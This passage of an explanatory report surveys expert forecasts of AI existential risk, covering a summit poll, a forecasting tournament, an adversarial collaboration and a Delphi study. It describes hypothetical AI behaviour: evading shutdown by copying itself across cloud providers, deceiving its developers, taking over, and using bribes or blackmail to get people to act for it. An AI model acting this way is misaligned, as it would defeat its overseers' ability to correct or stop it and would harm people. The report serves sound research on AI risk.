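People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

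The question doesn't mention AI, so these figures also include nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could end human control of the future. One attendee said most of their probability came from such effects of technological progress, for example a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were alive.

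The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of it by 2033, and nobody's date was later than 2045. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation between the AGI date and the risk estimate was only −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

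The correlation of −0.25 between attendees' expected AGI dates and their risk estimates means that differences in the dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the estimates. If you guessed an attendee's risk estimate without knowing anything about them, you would typically be off by about 24 points. Knowing when they expect AGI would reduce that to about 23.

A weak correlation can still go with a steep slope, because correlation measures how closely the answers follow the line. The attendees' dates were fairly close together. If their standard deviation was perhaps four years, each year later went with an estimate about 1.5 points lower, or 15 points over a decade. But with only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.48 and zero, so there might be no relationship.

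Even if the relationship is real, it doesn't show that attendees think delay reduces the risk. Nearly all of them expect AGI long before 2100, so the 2100 deadline can't explain much of the relationship. Perhaps they think a late arrival leaves more time to prepare. Or perhaps the people most impressed by AI's abilities both expect AGI sooner and find it harder to imagine controlling it.

Several people objected to how the organisers presented the results. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that group, polled everyone, and then described the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook, but said that attendees' votes soon decided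 which memos were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The memos were mainly about which risks deserve more money and staff, so they cast more doubt on the survey's results about priorities than on the 25% figure.

Another commenter objected mainly to calling the attendees leaders, because he thought so large a gathering includes people of very different standing in the field. He also listed groups that say they care about existential risk but don't share the outlook the event selected for, including Pause AI (which campaigns to halt AI development), the circle around Yudkowsky's institute, and academic machine-learning researchers. Inviting more people from the first two groups would probably raise the median, and inviting more academics would probably lower it. A summit on existential risk will still attract few people who think the risk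 is negligible, so 25% is almost certainly higher than the median among AI researchers overall.

Selection could also have weakened the correlation. If people enter this field because they expect AGI soon or because they think it extremely dangerous, then those in the field who expect AGI late will mostly be people who think it is dangerous. This would hide part of any link between late dates and low risk, so the correlation might be stronger in a broader group.

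Interviews with insiders also draw on unrepresentative samples. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published videos with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at around one half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

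### What respondents assume about the response

None of these extinction questions specifies what respondents should assume about regulation, safety research or a slowdown. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption when they estimate HLMI dates, but it doesn't repeat this condition for the extinction questions. Two researchers who are equally afraid of the technology could therefore give very different answers if they expect different responses from society. A reader of Hanania's article suspected that some respondents who gave low estimates were already assuming a ban or strict regulation.

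At least one summit attendee wrote that competition between companies and countries means superintelligence will get built, and that they couldn't see how humans would keep control of it. Other attendees may have included a good chance of an international agreement in their estimates, but the published results don't separate the two groups.

This also makes changes over time hard to interpret. The median may have risen to 10% because researchers came to see AI as more dangerous, or because they lost confidence that anyone would restrain it. AI Impacts could find out by asking each person for two estimates, one assuming no additional measures and one including whatever they expect people to do. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged risks under business as usual, though for smaller catastrophes and only over five years.

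## A forecasting tournament and a structured debate

Survey respondents don't have to defend their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2026 expert panel on AGI dates, has twice brought together people with very different estimates to see whether debate would narrow their disagreement.

From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of various disasters by 2100. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the medians for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). "Catastrophe" in the table covers both extinction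 and disasters that most people would survive.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI-caused catastrophe | AI-caused extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and neither group persuaded the other much. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and biological dangers, but the gap was much wider for AI. The two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025, before either date.)

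Critics thought the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade one another. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too many other questions to answer. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, reported that team discussions tailed off over the months.

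### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more time for each of them. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in Risk Analysis.

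The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

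Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's position and they looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement. Between calls, they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and could attend three question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind.

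All 22 estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable would not count, though it would be a catastrophe by Carlsmith's standard.

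| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised theirs, but some of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six said they lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. The three had become more hopeful about society's response, and their view of the technology may not have changed.

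The strict definition doesn't explain the gap either. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an important omission. The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out that group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, thought this was how the two sides differed: the sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for disaster, while the concerned group multiplied those of the steps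 needed for safety.

People in adversarial collaborations often hold on to their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could test their theories by running experiments together, which isn't possible with human extinction.

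### How to put a value on a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's belief about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A good crux has an uncertain answer that could change that belief a lot. For example, news that AI had killed a million people would alarm almost everyone, but someone who thinks this has a one in a thousand chance of happening by 2030 will probably learn very little by waiting to see whether it does.

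Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two requirements in a measure they call the value of information. It starts from a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe, which for an estimate p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when she is certain either way and highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of the crux is the amount of uncertainty she expects the answer to remove:

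value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

(This formula reproduces the values in their worked examples.) They used logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

In the study's example, a woman called Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty over whether the catastrophe will happen, which made the question a strong crux by the study's standards.

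Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each crux would narrow a disagreement, because a question can matter to two people without bringing their estimates closer together. For example, Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.20%, while Yael, a concerned participant, puts it at 22.9%. Their crux is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

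| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their two probabilities, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives a 22% chance of a yes. On the study's logarithmic scale, the answer should remove 5.35% of their disagreement, which the study converts to 1.2 percentage points. (Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 1 point.)

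Even this small narrowing depends on an assumption about whose probability is right. Yael can't expect the answer to lower her estimate, because her two conditional figures average out to the 22.9% she started with. The expected gap in percentage points shrinks only because the calculation combines her 31.5% with Blake's 15%, which makes a reassuring answer likelier than she thinks it is. If her 31.5% is right, they should expect to disagree as much in 2031 as in 2023.

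### Which questions scored highest

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best of them into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, plus four that they spent about an hour on. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the METR question would narrow their disagreement more than any other. The runner-up, whether an AI will write and deploy better AI software without being asked, came first for seven pairs.

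The table gives each group's median answers for eight of the questions. For comparison, the concerned group initially put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
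| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are in a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts picked by the concerned group accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
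| Countries enforce a pause in AI capabilities research for six months or more | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
| The US requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two events, the second worse than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

If METR finds these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to 1%, but the median concerned participant's stays at 25%. Some concerned participants would worry more because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would worry less because testers would have caught the problem in time and governments might act on it. One said the finding would both shorten timelines and improve the chance of an adequate policy response, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

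The answer may also depend on how strictly the judges read the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, asked what counts as evading deactivation. Renting servers from several cloud providers, so that a copy of the AI survives if one provider shuts it down, is much easier than breaking into secure computing centres.

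Each group cared most about whether its own authorities would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question with the highest median value was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, the highest-value question with a 2030 deadline was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The question listed five researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said that a change of mind among these researchers would not affect their own estimates, and for the median pair, learning the answer would widen the disagreement by about 10%. Participants were probably thinking about evidence rather than planning to follow the crowd. If people whose reasoning you respect change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence, but you won't assume this about people whose reasoning you already think is flawed.

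Some popular topics had little effect on the estimates. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government made companies test AI before deploying it.

The concerned group's estimate changes far more with an international pause, falling from 25% to 9% if countries enforce one. As with Lifland's table, though, the difference doesn't measure the effect of the pause itself, because most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence about the kind of world they would be in.

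The question about two deadly AI incidents shows how unstable such answers can be. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to think, their median estimate of the risk after such incidents was 37%, so they took the incidents as a bad sign. When they had an hour to think about a fuller version of the question, their median was 17%, below their initial estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned camp apparently includes both forecasters who expect warning events to save humanity and forecasters who think the warnings would only show that control is already slipping.

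No question with a 2030 deadline closed much of the gap, which is unsurprising because most of the period up to 2100 comes after 2030. The sceptics also started with estimates so low that they couldn't expect to raise them much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance that later evidence will justify an estimate of 1%, because otherwise their present estimate should already be higher. And the participants may have missed better questions.

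### A longer horizon and milder disasters

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, caused either by people misusing AI or by the AI itself going wrong. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were much closer together on this question.

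| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure is a median.) The concerned group thinks most of the danger falls in this century, and that later centuries will be fairly safe if humanity gets through it. The sceptics put the danger per decade slightly higher in the next century than in this one. 80,000 Hours highlighted this result in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), after interviewing Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders.

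The estimates only partly support the conclusion that the two groups agree about whether AI will bring disaster and differ only about when, because the survey changed the outcome as well as the time horizon. Adding the milder outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 7.6% and the concerned group's from 20% to 35%. The concerned group's estimate is then less than five times the sceptics', but the gap has grown from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then narrows the gap to 10 points.

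The groups also had different disasters in mind. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. For people misusing AI so badly that well-being collapses, the median was 2% among the concerned and 4% among the sceptics. A sceptic who says 30% and a concerned participant who says 40% may therefore expect quite different outcomes, and their similar totals don't show that they agree about the long-run risk of extinction.

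The two groups' timelines for powerful AI don't explain their disagreement either. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability that it arrives by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' 0.12% estimate implies a risk of about 0.13% given that it arrives by 2100, and the concerned group's 20% implies about 23%. Swapping the two groups' timelines would leave both estimates almost unchanged.

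The two groups do differ on how long powerful AI will take to become dominant. The institute asked when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Someone who expects AI to take four centuries to gain that much power has reason to doubt that it will wipe out humanity by 2100. A sceptic called James said he would see the risk quite differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

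But three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", so they dispute whether it will happen at all. The question is also hard to interpret. The commenter on LessWrong wondered whether it covers people who follow the advice of trustworthy AIs, or who gradually turn into AIs by enhancing themselves. Some participants also didn't think losing this position would necessarily be bad.

The sceptics gave low estimates but still cared about the risk. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

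### What each side took for granted

The sceptics thought that powerful AI would spread slowly. Even if AI can do more than 95% of cognitive work, people may be needed for the rest for a long time, just as self-driving cars have struggled with the last few difficult situations. Robots may lag behind software, and an AI would need reliable machines to control the physical world. Businesses take years to adopt new tools, and anything an AI invents must also be manufactured and adopted. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, either because it costs too much or they collectively decide not to. The median in the concerned group was 4%.

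Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run the economy, but it offers less protection against a system that becomes dangerous inside the company that builds it, before customers use it. The concerned participants had this kind of case in mind. They expected AI that matches human researchers to speed up AI research, quickly leading to far more capable systems. They also doubted that an AI would need robots, since it could act through computers or use bribes and blackmail to get people to act for it.

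The sceptics also trusted people to correct their mistakes. They expected the dangers to become visible before they became critical, and one argued that experts underestimate how much very good but imperfect safeguards can help. James thought that even a METR finding of dangerous abilities would probably lead people to work harder on alignment. Concerned participants replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to keep developing AI, and that coordinating on safety will get harder as AI becomes more valuable.

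The two groups disagreed more fundamentally about which precedents are relevant. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions built on long chains of reasoning usually fail. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

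Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the concerned group gives more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether the group does this in general. One pointed out that the study doesn't show whether its members trust such arguments on other subjects or only on AI, where they might be attached to the conclusion. Another thought the position itself requires such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can cite the historical record. The first reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable, and that the people making them should worry that they failed to persuade a group of proven forecasters. The strength of that reply depends on whether skill at forecasting events a year or two away, where most of the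 evidence about superforecasters comes from, carries over to forecasts for 2100.

The sceptics had more faith in society's response, yet they expected less regulation in the near term. They gave a 10% chance that the United States would require tests before deployment by 2030, while the concerned group gave 80%. For an intergovernmental AI safety body with a budget above $20 million and both the US and China as members, the figures were 15% and 25%. The sceptics' position is consistent if they think people will act once a danger appears and don't expect a serious one before 2030. But then their low estimates of the risk depend on how people will behave in an emergency, and they can learn little about that from most of the laws governments pass beforehand.

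The concerned participants expected the testing law to pass and thought it would make no difference, since their median estimate was 21% with or without it. They also differed in how much their estimates had already accounted for society's response. One participant went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and said they had more or less left it out before.

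## Forecasts that fix the speed of progress or the response

A forecaster is less likely to forget regulation if the question specifies what to assume about it. Researchers can also fix the speed of AI progress and ask for a separate probability under each assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for speed, a team led by Alexander Saeri of MIT did it for the effort companies and governments make, and Ryan Greenblatt did it for political will and the time it provides.

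### A slow and a rapid 2030

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026 with its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if progress up to 2030 is slow, and the chance if it is rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

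*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the institute's researchers, describes similar scenarios in more detail. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded forecasters that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

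The table gives the median expert's answers on catastrophe.

| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

None of these figures is an estimate of p(doom). They count a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, even though most people would survive it and civilisation might recover. They also exclude an AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

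The 10% is surprisingly low, since AI experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 panel consists of different people, so individual experts may not have changed their minds, but this panel's experts seem less worried even when assuming rapid progress, which ought to raise their estimates.

After 2050, the ratio between the two columns stays at five and the gap in percentage points doubles. If speed only brought the danger forward, the columns should draw closer together by 2100. A slow start might postpone powerful AI, and some of the danger, beyond 2100, but this can't explain much of the gap. In the spring, the institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100. If a slow start cuts that to 50%, and a catastrophe requires AGI, the risk if AGI arrives is 4% in the slow world,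 still less than half the 10% in the rapid one. An AGI that arrived in the 2080s would have fewer years in which to do harm before 2100, so the true gap may be smaller. The experts apparently think that a later AGI would also be safer, and by a wider margin than Lifland did in 2022, when he put the risk only a third higher for AGI in 2025–2030 than for AGI after 2060.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

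They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules first. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause such an event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, and, if this happens, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. That offers little reassurance about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, although the 16% averages over all speeds of progress and should be higher in that scenario.

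The kind of warning also matters. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A power cut caused by faulty AI might lead to stricter reliability tests, but these would do little about a system that behaves well until it can take over. The median expert does expect some government action, and gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

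Panelists also argued about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Those who gave AI a large share said it is becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. If a nuclear war started after an AI gave a false warning, the first group would probably count it as an AI catastrophe and the second might not. Some of the fivefold increase could therefore come from AI being involved in more of the disasters, rather than from an increase in disasters.

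### What the scenarios leave open

As with Lifland's table, the 8-point difference by 2100 doesn't measure how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down, because rapid progress tends to come with heavy investment, fierce competition and weak regulation, each of which could be dangerous by itself.

A small example shows how far this could go. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and that the risk is 1% in a cautious world and 11% in a reckless one, whatever the speed. Nine in ten reckless worlds see rapid progress, but only one in ten cautious worlds do, and the rest see slow progress. Then

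risk if rapid = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

risk if slow = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These match the panel's medians exactly, even though speed has no effect on safety in this example, so a government that slowed AI down without making its companies more careful would not make anyone safer. The panelists' explanations are good evidence that they think speed matters, but the two medians don't show how much of the gap they attribute to it.

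To isolate the effect of delay, the institute would have to describe a cause of delay that has little to do with caution. For example, it could ask how the risk would change if an earthquake destroyed several chip factories and everything else stayed the same. Experts would still have to guess at the answer.

A forecast can also fix the rate of progress instead of the level AI has reached. In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked what would follow if progress became three times as fast, measured by growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It used a higher risk of COVID-level disasters and unprecedented rises or falls in the world's energy consumption as signs of upheaval. This condition is closer to what a company might observe as it happens. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which falls short of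 the pilot's condition, though the estimate's upper bound of three times would meet it.

Getting a single figure from the panel requires knowing how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, objected that nobody had asked for that probability. Panelists had predicted how many of their colleagues would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected the wording, so the 23% is now the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". This share can differ from the probability of rapid progress, because an expert who expects panelists to disagree about which scenario fits best could predict that a quarter of them will choose "rapid" whatever happens by 2030.

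*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* makes a different complaint, that people had to choose among three fixed scenarios. Because they chose the closest match, "rapid" also covers anything faster, including superintelligence before 2030. If experts read the catastrophe question the same way, their 10% averages over AI that barely meets the "rapid" description and AI that far exceeds it. In that case, 10% is not the panel's estimate of the risk for someone who expects the more advanced AI.

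Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities in their study of the economy, and the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves almost 39% for slow. A forecaster might round this to 40% slow, 40% moderate and 20% rapid. If she accepts the panel's medians for 2100 and guesses 4% for moderate progress, her overall risk is

0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%

One superforecaster, who was much more confident that AI would advance quickly, reported on the blog Bayesian Investor giving 3% to slow progress, 48% to moderate and 49% to rapid. With those weights and the same risks, the total is 6.9%. This large shift toward faster progress adds only 2.5 points because no scenario in the calculation has a risk above 10%.

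The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, conducted in June and July 2026 and reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered what people would gain from rapid progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would save about 57 million lives. By comparison, an extra 8% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity means at least 65 million expected deaths.

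The two totals are too close for these forecasts alone to show whether slow progress would be better. The first counts only one benefit, fewer deaths from three diseases, but the experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The second is a minimum, because a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, and it leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Slower progress might also only delay the benefits.

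### Business as usual and pragmatic mitigations

Saeri's team held society's response fixed and left the speed of progress open. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, they consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons people had given, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

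The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this first assuming business as usual, where organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", where they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

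Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three have little to do with losing control of AI. The table shows the four risks most closely related to loss of control.

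| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has dangerous capabilities, such as deception or copying itself | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| People use AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Developers or states race and release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

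These percentages are less alarming than they sound beside the panel's 1% by 2030, because "catastrophic" here includes much milder outcomes. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably grave harm to democracy, rights or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Hurricane Katrina, which did not threaten human survival, cost more than $100 billion.

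Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Even the new threshold may be easy to reach if an expert adds up losses over five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would total about $105 billion, though AI would account for only part of that.

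The low threshold doesn't fully explain the Delphi study's high figures. The institute's panel gave about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. That threshold requires far fewer deaths than the Delphi study's and about the same financial damage, yet the Delphi experts gave each of two risks a chance of more than 20%. Some of them may have been counting intangible harms, which the panel's question leaves out.

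Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the institute reports medians. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean on the general extinction question was about three times the median. The people who rated misalignment were self-described experts on it, who may well be more worried about it than other AI researchers are.

Readers also can't combine the estimates for the 24 risks into an overall probability of catastrophe, because the risks overlap heavily. A single AI-designed pandemic could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a failure of governance. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But if every catastrophe belonged to several categories, the overall chance could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers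 not to infer one.

### How much the mitigations achieve

The experts thought mitigations would remove about half of the danger from the four risks in the table. Ord similarly thinks the response he expects will halve total existential risk, although he is estimating the chance of a far worse outcome over a much longer period.

The fall from 18 risks to five exaggerates the improvement. Many of the risks started only just above 10%, so a modest reduction was enough to take them below it. False information, for example, started at 12.8%. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, the team argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But in the paper itself, the team describes 10% as a convenient reference level and acknowledges that slightly different definitions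 of harm could move some risks above or below it.

The experts also had no specific measures to evaluate. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a specific budget would influence the answers without meaning much to anyone. As a result, one expert might have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law with inspectors. The team acknowledges that the study doesn't show which measures would work.

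Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. It would be surprising if practical measures worked almost equally well against biased hiring software, power-hungry data centres and AI that deceives its developers. Perhaps many experts assumed that effort would reduce every risk by a similar amount, instead of thinking about each one separately. The chance of a catastrophe fell most for risks with high initial estimates, and Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations that they can't distinguish with their data. Those risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or their estimates may have had further to fall.

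The same experts answered under both assumptions, so the gap between their answers can't be due to sampling different people. But they knew which answer assumed mitigations, and hardly anyone will say that sensible precautions make things worse. The study measured how much the experts expect an unspecified effort to help.

### Greenblatt's five plans

An international agreement or a ten-year slowdown is a much bigger step than a pragmatic mitigation. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers how much risk of AI takeover would remain at five levels of political will, from close global cooperation to hardly any effort.

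| Plan | Who makes the effort | What they have to work with |
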